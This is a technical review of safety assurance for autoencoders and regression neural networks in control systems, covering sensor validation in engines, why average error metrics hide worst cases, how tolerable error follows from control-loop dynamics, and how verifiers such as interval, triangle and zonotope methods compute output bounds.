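# Safety assurance of autoencoders and other learned regression models in control systems

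## Where learned regression models feed decisions, and why average accuracy is not enough

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and acts on a physical process, such as a battery, a turbine or a vehicle. Sensors measure the process, a controller compares the measurements with a target, and valves, motors or switches carry out the controller's commands. In some of these systems, a learned model sits between the sensors and the controller. A model that outputs one or more numbers rather than a category is a regression model. It may estimate a battery's remaining charge or replace a faulty pressure reading. Safety assurance for such a model means showing that its outputs stay within limits the rest of the system can tolerate.

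Much of the published work concerns neural networks, which are chains of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed, usually nonlinear function. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network turns any list of $m$ numbers into a list of $n$ numbers, even when the input resembles none of the examples.

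### How an autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The first half, the encoder, turns the input into a shorter list of numbers, the code. The second half, the decoder, expands the code to the original length to produce the reconstruction. The narrow middle layer, or bottleneck, prevents the network from passing each number straight through. The network can still rebuild the input because measurements of one physical process depend on each other. For example, the pressures, temperatures and shaft speeds of an engine in steady running all follow from a few underlying conditions, so a few numbers can represent them all.

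The design that sensor engineers later took up came from chemical engineering. Kramer (1991), in *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis Using Autoassociative Neural Networks*, wrote the encoder as a function $G$ and the decoder as a function $H$, so that measurements $y$ give a code $t = G(y)$ and a reconstruction $y' = H(t)$. ("Autoassociative network" is the older name for an autoencoder.) Neither function can learn from examples alone, because nobody knows the right code in advance. Kramer's way round this was to join the two in series. The input and the desired output of the joined network are then both the measurements themselves, and training minimises the sum of squared errors over $n$ observations of $m$ variables:

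$$E = \sum_{p=1}^{n} \sum_{i=1}^{m} (y_i - y_i')_p^2$$

Kramer also argued that $G$ and $H$ each need a nonlinear hidden layer, which makes three hidden layers including the bottleneck. If the bottleneck is the only hidden layer and its units are linear, the network is equivalent to principal component analysis, the standard linear method for the same job. Later networks have used different numbers of layers, but they are still commonly trained to minimize squared error.

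### From compression to sensor validation

After training, Kramer split the network and, for most purposes, kept only the encoder. Engineers who worked on sensors kept the whole network because they wanted the reconstruction.

*Sensor Failure Detection and Recovery by Neural Networks* (Guo and Nurre, 1991), from NASA's Lewis Research Center, proposed using neural networks to find failed sensors and recover their readings. Its example was the Space Shuttle Main Engine, whose dynamics are complicated and sometimes poorly known. In *Neural network based sensor validation for reusable rocket engines*, Guo and Musgrave (1995) ran a scheme based on dimensionality reduction in a simulation of that engine's control, with the network inside the loop. Nuclear engineers also applied autoassociative networks to power plant sensors in the 1990s. For aircraft engines, *Using Neural Networks for Sensor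 Validation* (Mattern, Jaw and colleagues, 1998) included the autoassociative network as one of two approaches.

*Neural Network-Based Sensor Validation for Turboshaft Engines* (Moller, Litt and Guo, 1998) describes an autoassociative network placed between the sensors and controllers of a simulated T700, the engine used in Black Hawk and Apache helicopters. According to the paper, training on healthy data gives the network a surface of plausible combinations of readings, and the network maps each new set of readings to the nearest point on that surface. The network therefore reduces the error in a set with one bad reading.

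How well this works depends on the width of the bottleneck. If it is too wide, the bad value passes through to the output, and if it is too narrow, the network loses information it needs for the good ones. Moller and colleagues tried several widths and chose four units, because the training error kept falling with four but stopped falling with three. They then trained the network in two rounds, first on 88 sets of healthy readings and then on 704 sets, of which 88 percent contained one false value.

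In operation, the network received the sensor readings every 0.006 seconds. When its estimate differed from a reading by more than a preset threshold, the scheme sent the controller the estimate instead of the reading. From then on, it also fed the estimate back into the network, so neither the controller nor the network used the failed sensor again.

### Repair, alarm and compressed state

The T700 scheme both raises an alarm about a sensor and repairs its signal. More recent systems often do only one of these, and some do neither and use the latent code instead.

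In repair, the controller reads the reconstruction. Pal and Johnson (2022) verified a network used this way in *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool*. In aviation, *A comprehensive framework for real-time sensor fault detection, isolation, and inference* (2026) applies an autoencoder to turbojet sensors. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a road traffic study, is a better example of repair with physical hardware in the loop, though its model is not an autoencoder. The study places a diffusion model, which removes noise from its input step by step, between the road sensors and the signal controller. When another component flags the sensor data as suspect, the model reconstructs the traffic state and passes it to the unmodified controller. The system ran for 9.16 hours with physical roadside sensors and a commercial signal controller.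 Processing took about 38 milliseconds of each one-second control interval.

When an autoencoder serves as an alarm, the system uses only its reconstruction error, the difference between its input and its output. Engineers train the autoencoder on healthy data only, so it reconstructs healthy signals well and unfamiliar ones badly, and a large error indicates a fault. *Fault Detection and Explainable Classification in Automotive HIL Validation via Denoising Autoencoders* (Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch, 2026) applies this method on two automotive test benches, one for a petrol engine and one for an electric vehicle, where real control units run against a simulated vehicle. It uses a denoising autoencoder, which is trained to recover the clean signal from inputs with added random noise. *An online learning framework for aero-engine sensor fault detection isolation and recovery* (Wang, He and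 colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of network for the detection step, on the sensors of aircraft engine control. *RAVEN* uses data from real jet-engine tests, and a separate regression model first removes the effect of changing operating conditions so that these changes do not cause false alarms.

The third use discards the decoder after training. The controller reads the code because the raw input is too large to learn from directly. *Towards Space-Based Environmentally-Adaptive Grasping* (2026) describes replacing raw sensory input with a compact code as a common approach. In *Latent Space Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Exploration* (2026), an autoencoder turns detailed maps of obstacles into 2,048 numbers, which form part of the input to the robots' learned controllers. *Real-time optimal control with shallow recurrent decoder networks* (Tomasetto, Braghin and colleagues, 2026)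 tests a related design in simulation, where an encoder compresses the recent history of a few sensors and a decoder turns the code into control actions. This is not strictly an autoencoder, because its output is not a copy of its input, but the controller also depends on a learned code.

The error that matters depends on the use. For an alarm, it is the reconstruction error, compared with the alarm threshold. For a repair, it is the distance between the reconstruction and the true signal. A large reconstruction error can be desirable in a repair, because the output should differ from the input if the network has removed a false spike. For a compressed state, it is the error in the code, whose numbers have no physical units, so it is much harder to say how much error is too much.

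### Numbers and categories

Much of neural network verification was developed for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. *Reachability-Based Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, 2024) describes how a classifier typically computes a probability for each category. The usual decision is the most probable category. If the only two categories are "healthy" and "faulty", and noise lowers the probability of "healthy" from 0.95 to 0.60, the decision is still "healthy", so the shift doesn't affect anything that acts on the decision.

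A regression model has no such margin built in. The T700 illustrates this. A mechanical unit in its fuel control sets the fuel flow by multiplying a scheduled ratio of fuel to pressure by the sensed pressure at the compressor exit. If the ratio is unchanged, a pressure reading 5 percent too low cuts the fuel by 5 percent, and a reading 10 percent too low cuts it by 10 percent.

Moller and colleagues simulated a large error of this kind, without any sensor validation, by making the sensed pressure drop suddenly to 50 pounds per square inch. Fuel flow fell, the turbines slowed, and the true pressure fell too. The fuel control reacted to the loss of speed by switching to its acceleration schedule, but the false reading did not rise as it would in a healthy engine, and the fuel valve went to its minimum. The power turbine dropped below 40 percent of its design speed, and the shaft torque, which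 keeps the helicopter in the air, fell to nearly zero.

Some small errors have no effect. The T700's electrical control unit has a dead band, a range around the target speed within which it makes no correction. In one simulated run, the estimated turbine speed settled close enough to the target for the unit to treat the engine as in trim, while the true speed was 0.4 percent away from the estimate. An error of 0.4 percent in a speed reading is probably harmless, but how much error is tolerable depends on the controller and the engine, and the network's training doesn't take that into account. An autoencoder alarm depends on whether a number crosses a threshold, so a small error can change the result only when that number is near the threshold.

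### The trouble with averages

Training on squared error minimises the total squared error over many examples, and accuracy is commonly reported as the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. Suppose a signal has 100 samples on a scale from 0 to 1, and a model gets 99 of them exactly right and one wrong by 0.3. The squared error for that sample is 0.09, the average over all 100 samples is 0.0009, and the root-mean-square error is 0.03. A reader might reasonably conclude that the model is accurate to about 3% of the scale, even though one sample was wrong by 30%.

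Quite different patterns of error lead to nearly the same figure:

| Errors in 100 samples | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample off by 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.3 |
| Ten samples off by 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.1 |
| All samples off by 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.03 |

If the system can tolerate an error of 0.15, only the first pattern, with its single error of 0.3, is dangerous. Yet it has the lowest mean absolute error, and its total squared error (0.09) is slightly lower than that of ten harmless errors of 0.1 (0.10), so training on squared error does not steer the network away from it. The root-mean-square error also becomes less informative about the largest error as the number of samples grows. If one sample among $N$ has an error of size $e$ and the other errors are zero, the root-mean-square error is $e/\sqrt{N}$. Over 10,000 samples,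 an error of 0.3 therefore gives a root-mean-square error of only 0.003.

A low average error can hide a large individual one. Moller and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of about 4 percent at the end of training, but any 100 values with that average could include one that is 40 percent out. The average also covers only steady running, because the training data contained nothing else. When they moved the pilot's power control from 50 to 53 percent within a tenth of a second, the network followed most signals about as well as before. However, it greatly underestimated the amplitude of the oscillation in the trim signal, which corrects the turbine's speed, and no average over the training data could have revealed this.

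Recent work still relies on averages. Abboush and colleagues report an average mean error below 0.03, and average F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.98 (the F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults found, and 1 is perfect). These measures suit their purpose, which is to direct test engineers to the suspicious parts of a long recording, but they would be weak evidence for a controller. Li and colleagues measure success mainly by average travel time, which fell by 6.77 percent under attacks on the sensor data and by 12.75 percent when sensors dropped out. Their hardware run of 32,389 cycles reached 99.79 percent decision availability. If that percentage counts cycles, decisions were unavailable in about 68 of them, and the percentage would be the same whether these were scattered one-second gaps or one unbroken gap of more than a minute.

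Reporting the largest error found in testing is better than reporting average accuracy, but a safety argument needs an upper bound on the error, and testing does not provide one. Testing samples a finite number of inputs and may miss the worst one, so the true worst-case error could be larger than any error observed.

### What a guarantee consists of

A verified output bound consists of a lower and an upper limit, with a proof that every output the model can produce from a given set of inputs lies between them. The set may include faulty inputs, for example every version of a signal in which one sample is off by up to a certain amount. Pal's approach compares the computed limits with the permissible ones. If both computed limits fall inside the permissible range, no input in the set can produce an output outside it.

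A method that computes such limits is sound if it never declares a property true when it is false, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Suppose a model's output always stays between 0.4 and 0.6, the system tolerates anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and a method returns the limits 0.2 and 0.9. These limits are correct because they contain every possible output, and the method may be sound. But they are too wide to show that the output stays within the tolerated range, which a complete method would eventually prove. Soundness is essential for safety because an unsound method can approve an unsafe model, while a method that is sound but incomplete can only fail to approve a safe one.

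Every such proof covers a stated set of inputs, and somebody has to relate that set to the conditions the system will meet. The system's operating domain is the range of conditions under which it is meant to work. The training data for the T700 network covered engine inlet temperatures from −40 to 74 degrees Fahrenheit and torques from 116 to 410 foot-pounds. Moller and colleagues describe this as most of the engine's operating envelope, so some operating conditions fall outside the training data.

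A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A verified output bound can be one piece of that evidence. Whoever writes the argument must also justify the choice of input set, explain what happens when the system leaves its operating domain, and justify the permissible deviation, ε, used to judge whether the bound is good enough. This deviation is the largest output error the rest of the system can tolerate.

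## Setting the requirement: how much output error is tolerable, and for which faults

The tolerable error depends on the controller and the physical process, so engineers can work it out before training a model. They start from a hazard, such as a pressure at which a vessel may burst, and turn it into a limit on the physical state. Then they find the largest error in the controller's input for which the state stays within that limit.

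### From a hazard to a permissible deviation

Take a process with one state $x$, the distance of a pressure from its target on a normalised scale. At each time step the state becomes

$$x^+ = ax + bu$$

where $u$ is the controller's command, $a$ describes how the state changes by itself and $b$ how strongly the command acts on it. The controller multiplies its reading by a gain $k$ and pushes in the opposite direction. The reading comes from a learned model, so it contains an error $e$:

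$$u = -k(x + e), \qquad |e| \le \varepsilon$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $x^+ = (a - bk)x - bke$, and therefore

$$|x^+| \le |a - bk|\,|x| + |bk|\,\varepsilon$$

The first term is what remains of the old deviation, and the second is what the model's error can add. If $|a - bk|$ is below 1, the controller shrinks the deviation at every step when there is no error. There is then a level at which the shrinking exactly offsets the worst error. Setting both sides equal to that level and solving gives

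$$|x| \le \frac{|bk|\,\varepsilon}{1 - |a - bk|}$$

A state that starts inside this bound stays inside it. If $|a - bk|$ is 1 or more, the worst errors accumulate without limit, so no positive ε is small enough.

With $a = 1.1$, the deviation grows by 10 percent per step without control. With $b = 1$ and $k = 0.6$, $a - bk$ is 0.5 and the bound is $0.6\varepsilon / 0.5 = 1.2\varepsilon$. If the hazard analysis limits the state to 0.06, then $\varepsilon$ can be at most 0.05. This bound is tight, because a constant error of −0.05 makes the state converge to 0.06.

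The condition applies at every step. If the state is at its target and the model makes one error of 0.3, the next state is 0.18 away, three times the limit.

The controller matters as much as the process. For the same process and the same limit of 0.06, different gains give quite different requirements:

| Gain $k$ | $a - bk$ | Bound on the state | Largest permissible ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.0ε | 0.030 |
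| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2ε | 0.050 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.11ε | 0.054 |
| 1.5 | −0.4 | 2.5ε | 0.024 |

Small errors build up under a weak controller, and a very strong controller overreacts to them. Anyone who retunes the controller therefore has to recalculate ε, even if the model hasn't changed. Real systems have several states, delays and command limits, which make the calculation harder. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) gives a method for certifying limits on both state and command when a neural network controls the process and the network's input has a bounded error at every step.

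Most published verifications of regression models, including the three described here, set ε without a calculation like the one above, although the figures in these three are all plausible. Pal and Johnson explain that the permissible range depends on the currents or voltages that the devices receiving the autoencoder's output can accept, but the two ranges they use, ±0.0389 and ±0.0233, are only examples. The same output bounds pass with the first range and fail at 5 of 100 time steps with the second. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, allow ±5 percent around a battery's charge and ±10 around an engine's remaining life. Azimian, Moshtagh and colleagues (2023), in *Analytical Verification of Deep Neural Network Performance*, study a network that estimates voltages throughout an electricity distribution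 grid from a few measuring points. They assume a permissible error of 1 percent for a test grid and tighten it to 0.2 percent for a real city grid, because that grid has to operate reliably.

According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets high-level objectives but gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the learned component.

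ε also belongs to one particular use of the model. In EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint project on formal methods, the example is a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings for maintenance on the ground. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the report of a competition between verification tools, includes a Collins remaining-life estimator and mentions that such a function could also inform pilots during flight. A misleading estimate in flight is a different hazard, so an ε justified for the maintenance hangar would not carry over.

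### The reference for the error

The error $e$ in the loop is the difference between the controller's reading and the true state. Verification papers often measure error against something other than the true state. Let $s$ be a clean signal, $F(s)$ the set of faulty versions of $s$ that the guarantee covers, $s'$ any member of that set, $f$ the model and $y$ the true physical quantity. Three properties are common, and each must hold for every $s'$ in $F(s)$.

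The first compares the output with the model's own output on the clean input:

$$|f(s') - f(s)| \le \varepsilon$$

This is robustness in the narrow sense. *Assessment of Neural Networks for Stream-Water-Temperature Prediction* (2021) points out that a regression network, unlike a classifier, cannot be expected to give exactly the same output after a small change to the input, so the property has to limit how far the output moves.

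The second compares an autoencoder's output with the clean signal, sample by sample:

$$|f(s')_i - s_i| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every sample } i$$

Pal and Johnson use this comparison. It suits signal repair, but the clean signal $s$ differs slightly from the physical quantity, because even a healthy sensor has a calibration error and perhaps a delay.

The third compares the output with the true quantity, which is what the loop calculation requires:

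$$|f(s') - y| \le \varepsilon$$

A model that outputs 0.5 for every input satisfies the first property perfectly, since no fault can change its output, but it is useless. When the true value is 0.9, it is wrong by 0.4. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, make the same objection to robustness verification in general, which shows that the output is stable around a chosen input but not that it is correct.

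Papers do not always distinguish between the properties. Pal and colleagues define robustness with the first formula, but in their experiments they place the permissible limits around the actual charge or remaining life. This makes little difference for an accurate model. But their engine model follows the actual remaining life poorly, so its failure to stay within the limits may have little to do with noise.

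### Splitting the error budget

The first and third properties are connected by the triangle inequality, which says that going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly:

$$|f(s') - y| \le |f(s') - f(s)| + |f(s) - y|$$

The total error is therefore at most the effect of the fault plus the model's error on the clean input. With ε at 0.05, an engineer might allow 0.02 for error on clean inputs and 0.03 for the effect of faults. Two teams can then work on the two parts with different methods. If the reference is a clean measurement, ε must also cover the sensor's own inaccuracy. Allowing 0.01 for the sensor would leave 0.04 for the other two parts.

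*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) uses such a budget for adaptive cruise control, in which a network estimates the distance to the car ahead. The distance error is the sum of the model's inaccuracy and the output change caused by a disturbed input. The certification algorithm bounds the second part. The resulting limit on the total, 0.1298, is small enough for the controller to remain safe under the assumed disturbance. This is roughly the calculation with ε above in reverse, because the paper bounds the error first and then checks the control loop.

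Reducing a network's error on noisy inputs can increase its error on clean ones. Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, trained a network to estimate how much fuel enters an engine from two sensors. Ordinary training gave a mean relative error of 6.6 percent on clean inputs and 45.6 percent under the worst permitted noise. Training against the worst noise reduced the error under that noise to 16.5 percent but raised the error on clean inputs to 10.8 percent. A budget that allows only 8 percent error on clean inputs would therefore rule out the network that handles noise much better. These figures are averages, so individual errors can be larger.

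Splitting the budget is cautious, because it assumes that both parts reach their maximum on the same input and in the same direction. When the true value is known, a verifier can search for the largest total error directly. Azimian and colleagues do this for the grid, with $y$ from a simulation of the power flows:

$$\max_{s'} |f(s') - y| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |s'_j - s_j| \le \alpha_j \text{ for every measurement } j$$

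Here $\alpha_j$ is the permitted error of measurement $j$. They also consider the reverse problem of finding the smallest input error that pushes the output error to a given limit. This is useful when ε is fixed but the size of the faults is uncertain. The result is a margin that engineers can compare with the accuracy of the sensors they buy.

### Range, monotonicity and physical limits

A single ε on both sides of the true value isn't always the right shape. If an engine part has 20 flights left, an estimate of 30 could leave it in service until it fails, while an estimate of 10 leads to an early replacement. The upper limit should then be tighter than the lower one. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, writes the requirement with separate limits, $l(s) \le f(s') \le u(s)$, for all inputs within 5 percent of $s$. For a model with several outputs, the verifier can combine the limits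 into one number:

$$g(s') = \max_i \max\bigl(f_i(s') - u_i(s),\; l_i(s) - f_i(s')\bigr)$$

The property holds exactly when the largest value of $g$ over the input set is zero or less. A positive value measures how far outside its limits the worst output is.

A range property requires the output to lie in a given range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges, so checking it does not require a true value for each input. For example, if vibration and temperature are both at healthy levels, the estimated life of a bearing should not be close to zero. The Collins benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* contains several such properties, whose complexity depends on the width of the ranges. Another benchmark in the same competition concerns networks that predict operating settings for a power grid. It limits how badly the predictions can violate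 constraints on the power balance at each node, the flow on each line, the output of each generator and the voltage. Such checks can catch physically impossible outputs when the correct output is unknown.

Monotonicity fixes the direction in which an output may move. Remaining life must not rise as wear increases. If $s'$ shows at least as much wear as $s$ on every wear-related input and is otherwise identical, then

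$$f(s') \le f(s)$$

*Remaining Useful Life Predictor for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) specifies stability and monotonicity as formal properties for such a predictor. The competition's version tests shifts of 5 to 20 percent.

Pal and colleagues formally require that for every shifted input $x'$ there exists a $\delta$ such that, if $x \le x' \le x + \delta$, then $f(x') \le f(x)$. Every model satisfies this condition if it is read literally, because for any $x'$ one can choose a $\delta$ so small that $x'$ lies outside the interval. The engineer has to fix $\delta$ first and require the inequality for every $x'$ in the interval. Their check on the engine, which fits a straight line to successive estimates, is also weaker than monotonicity. For example, the estimates 10, 8, 9 and 6 have a falling trend line, even though the third is higher than the second.

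A monotonic model can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that always outputs 0.5 is monotonic. Enforcing monotonicity can also reduce accuracy. *Degradation Modeling and Prognostic Analysis Under Unknown Failure Modes* (2024) adds a training penalty to make remaining-life predictions more monotonic, and finds a trade-off with accuracy that is worst for long remaining lives. A training penalty only discourages violations, so the trained model still needs verification.

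### Which faults belong in the input set

Each of these properties holds only for the faults in $F(s)$, and different faults require different sets:

| Fault | Faulty signal | What the engineer has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Spike | $s'_i = s_i + d$ at one sample, the rest unchanged | Largest size of $d$, and where it can occur |
| Drift | $s'_t = s_t + r(t - t_0)$ from time $t_0$ on | Fastest rate $r$, and longest time before detection |
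| Dropout | $s'_t = c$ during a gap | The value $c$ (zero or the last good reading), and longest gap |
| Bounded noise | $s_t - \delta \le s'_t \le s_t + \delta$ at every sample | The size $\delta$ for each sensor |

Pal and Johnson put one spike in each signal and assume its position is known, but in operation a spike can occur at any time. To show that a model tolerates any single spike in a signal of 100 samples, the verifier has to cover 100 positions, or 4,950 pairs of positions if there are two spikes.

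A drift that never exceeds $\delta$ lies inside the noise set of size $\delta$, so a proof for the noise set also covers the drift. But the noise set also contains jagged signals that no drift would produce, and accounting for them can make the verifier's output bounds unnecessarily wide. Sets built around small errors are poorly suited to dropout, because a sensor that goes to zero when the true reading is 0.9 has an error of 0.9.

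For time series with several measured quantities, or features, Pal and colleagues distinguish four patterns of noise. The noise affects one feature or all of them, and it does so at one time step or at all of them. In their experiments each input covers 30 time steps, with 5 features for the battery and 17 for the engine. The number of input values that may change varies enormously:

| Pattern | Battery | Engine |
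|---|---|---|
| One feature, one time step | 1 | 1 |
| One feature, all time steps | 30 | 30 |
| All features, one time step | 5 | 17 |
| All features, all time steps | 150 | 510 |

At the same noise size, the last pattern includes all the others, so a proof for it would also cover them. In the one-feature cases, Pal and colleagues picked the feature at random, and they applied the engine's single-step noise at the final time step. A proof for one feature at the final step doesn't cover the same noise in another feature or earlier in the signal.

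They left out the last pattern for the engine because it required too much computation, and they add that noise affecting all features for a long period is unlikely in industry. That may be true of large disturbances, but ordinary measurement noise affects every sensor at every time step, so the omitted pattern describes normal operation when the noise is small. A shared power supply or electrical ground can also disturb many sensors together.

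### Where fault sizes should come from

The best sources for a fault size are the sensor's specification, measurements of its noise and records of its past failures. Azimian and colleagues take a total error of 0.05 percent for their grid sensors and derive limits of 0.05 percent on magnitudes and 0.025 degrees on angles. Wong and colleagues use the noise levels in their measurements, 1 percent for the first sensor and 0.1 percent for the second. For a dropout or a broken wire, the fault size is usually the sensor's full range.

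Noise can exceed a specified limit. If it follows a normal distribution, about one reading in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the true value. At one reading per second, that is about one every six minutes. A proof that assumes bounded noise doesn't cover readings outside the bound, however small the output error is within it. But the proof doesn't depend on the shape of the noise distribution. Azimian and colleagues stress this advantage because most studies of grid sensors assume normally distributed noise, and real noise may be different.

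Checks upstream of the model also affect the choice of input set. The grid estimator has a procedure that detects and corrects bad measurements, but Azimian and colleagues note that small errors get past it. If such a check catches only errors above 2 percent and the proof covers errors up to 0.05 percent, errors between those sizes reach the model without any guarantee. The input set should therefore include errors at least up to the size that the check reliably catches.

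Noise bounds set as percentages are convenient but often have little to do with how sensors fail. Ducoffe's bound of 5 percent of the input value allows almost no error when the reading is close to zero, though a real sensor may be just as noisy there. Pal and colleagues set the battery noise at 1 to 10 percent of the mean. Suppose a cell's voltage ranges from 3.0 to 4.2 volts, with a mean of 3.6. Ten percent of the mean is 0.36 volts, or 30 percent of the range. The current alternates between charging and discharging, so its mean can be close to zero, and 10 percent of that mean may allow hardly any error.

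A more serious problem arises when the model's performance influences the fault size. In the competition's power-grid benchmark, the proposers adjusted both the size of the input changes and the tolerated violation according to whether a simple search could easily find a failure. They also acknowledge that the input changes don't exactly match physical laws. Adjusting the difficulty this way is sensible for a competition, whose problems should be neither trivial nor hopeless. In a safety requirement it would be circular, because the fault would be chosen partly according to whether the model could withstand it.

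Choosing very large faults to be on the safe side can make the requirement impossible to meet. Suppose two true states, 0.2 apart, can produce the same faulty input. The model must give the same output for both, so it is wrong by at least 0.1 for one of them. If ε is 0.05, no model can meet the requirement. Yang and Rinard's definition of error accounts for this by taking the worst case over all true values that could have produced a given input. An engineer with this problem needs another sensor, a narrower set of faults or a controller that tolerates more error.

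### One recorded signal or the whole operating domain

A local guarantee covers the faulty versions of one recorded signal. A whole-domain guarantee covers the faulty versions of every signal that can occur in the operating domain $D$. For robustness, the difference is one extra condition:

$$\text{Local:} \quad |f(s') - f(s)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } s' \in F(s)$$

$$\text{Whole domain:} \quad |f(s') - f(s)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } s \in D \text{ and every } s' \in F(s)$$

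Local guarantees are easier to obtain, and a recording often comes with a trusted reference value. But the next signal in operation won't be identical to any recording, and it may lie outside all the small sets the verifier has checked. *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (2019) similarly notes that even a perfectly trained network offers no assurance for parts of the operating domain far from its training data.

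In this literature, a "global" result may cover only part of the input domain. Pal and colleagues use the word for the percentage of 100 consecutive time steps at which the local property holds. If each input window starts one step after the previous one, neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 time steps, and the 100 results cover a rather small part of the battery's or engine's possible behaviour. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replace whole-domain properties with local ones at the points of a test dataset, which they consider representative. They leave a bound on the error of that replacement to future work, so for now the guarantees are only local.

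Guaranteeing correctness over the whole input domain requires a description of the world as well as data. Yang and Rinard specify a set of physical states and an observation process, which gives the inputs that each state can produce. In their example of a camera pointed at a road, the states are all sideways positions from −40 to 40 units and all viewing angles from −60 to 60 degrees, and the observation process is a geometric model of the camera. Every possible image then has a known true position, so they can bound the error everywhere by dividing the states into small cells. The guarantee depends on how accurately the camera and the road are modeled. In *Generate and Verify* (2020), a decoder generates the images from physical configurations, and the verifier checks the decoder and the regression model together. This covers infinitely many images, but only those that the decoder can produce.

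An autoencoder's operating domain has to exclude signals that the physical process cannot produce, which requires a model of how the process's measurements depend on each other. A box, which sets only a minimum and a maximum for each sample, is not enough. Because the code is shorter than the signal, Lebesgue's covering theorem, a result in topology, implies that any continuous encoder gives some two signals on opposite sides of the box the same code, and therefore the same reconstruction. The two signals differ by the full width of the box in at least one sample, so the reconstruction of at least one of them is wrong there by at least half that width. If every sample can range from 0 to 1, the worst error is at least 0.5, ten times the permissible deviation in the example above, even with no fault in the input.

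## Computing verified output bounds

Once an engineer has chosen the input set and the permissible deviation, a verifier can compute the output bound by passing the whole input set through the network one layer at a time. In Pal and colleagues' definition, the set of values that can leave the first layer becomes the input set of the second, and so on until the last layer, whose output set is the network's reachable set. Computing the exact reachable set often requires too much computation, so most methods compute a larger set that is easier to describe. The resulting bound is still sound but may be too wide to prove the requirement.

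### Linear steps and ReLU units

Each layer starts with weighted sums, $z = Wx + b$, where $W$ holds the weights and $b$ the constants. This step loses nothing if the verifier describes the set by a centre and directions. Suppose the inputs are $x = c + \alpha v$, where $c$ is the clean signal, $v$ marks the faulty sample and $\alpha$ is the size of the spike. Then

$$z = (Wc + b) + \alpha\,(Wv)$$

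The centre and the direction change, but $\alpha$ and its limits stay the same. Convolutional layers, which slide one short list of weights along the signal, are linear in the same sense.

The activation function comes next. Verification is easiest to explain for the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs $\max(0, z)$. If $z$ is never negative in the set, the output equals $z$, and if $z$ is never positive, the output is zero. Both cases are linear. A unit whose input can have either sign is harder to handle because its input range includes the corner of the graph at zero.

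For such a unit, the verifier can either split the set at the corner and treat the halves separately, which is exact, or enclose the graph in a simpler shape, which is an over-approximation. With 30 such units, splitting can produce up to $2^{30}$ cases, about a billion. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) calls formal verification NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

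### Intervals and the triangle relaxation

The cheapest method keeps only a lower limit $l_j$ and an upper limit $u_j$ for each value. For a weighted sum, the lower limit uses the lowest inputs where the weight is positive and the highest where it is negative:

$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_{w_j > 0} w_j l_j + \sum_{w_j < 0} w_j u_j$$

The formula for the upper limit swaps $l_j$ and $u_j$. ReLU turns the limits into $\max(0, l)$ and $\max(0, u)$. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

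A very small network shows what goes wrong. It has one input $d$ between −0.2 and 0.2, and its output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(d) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-d)$$

This is the absolute value of $d$, so the true range of $y$ is 0 to 0.2. Interval arithmetic gives each of the two units the range 0 to 0.2, so their sum has the range 0 to 0.4. An output of 0.4 would require $d$ to be 0.2 and −0.2 at the same time, but the intervals contain no information that rules this out.

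The triangle relaxation keeps the connection to $d$. If a ReLU input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the smallest convex shape around the graph is a triangle with these sides:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge 0, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge z, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

In the example, the upper sides are $0.5d + 0.1$ for the first unit and $-0.5d + 0.1$ for the second. Adding them cancels $d$ and gives an upper limit of 0.2. The lower limit is 0 because neither unit can be negative. The triangle relaxation therefore gives the true range. If the system tolerates outputs up to 0.3, the triangle relaxation can verify this network, but interval bounds cannot.

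### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope is a set with a centre $c$ and several directions $v_i$, each with its own weight:

$$x = c + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1$$

Zonotopes can be passed through linear layers exactly. For a ReLU unit that can change sign, the verifier encloses the graph between two parallel lines and adds one new direction to the zonotope to cover the gap between them. In the example, the first unit lies between $0.5d$ and $0.5d + 0.1$, so the zonotope represents it as $0.5d + 0.05 + 0.05\alpha_1$, and the second unit as $-0.5d + 0.05 + 0.05\alpha_2$. Their sum is $0.1 + 0.05\alpha_1 + 0.05\alpha_2$, which ranges from 0 to 0.2, the same range as with the triangle.

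The two methods differ only for the first unit. The zonotope gives it a range from −0.1 to 0.2, although a ReLU output is never negative. In return, computing the limits of a zonotope only requires adding absolute values. The amount of computation grows with the number of directions, which increases with every unit that can change sign.

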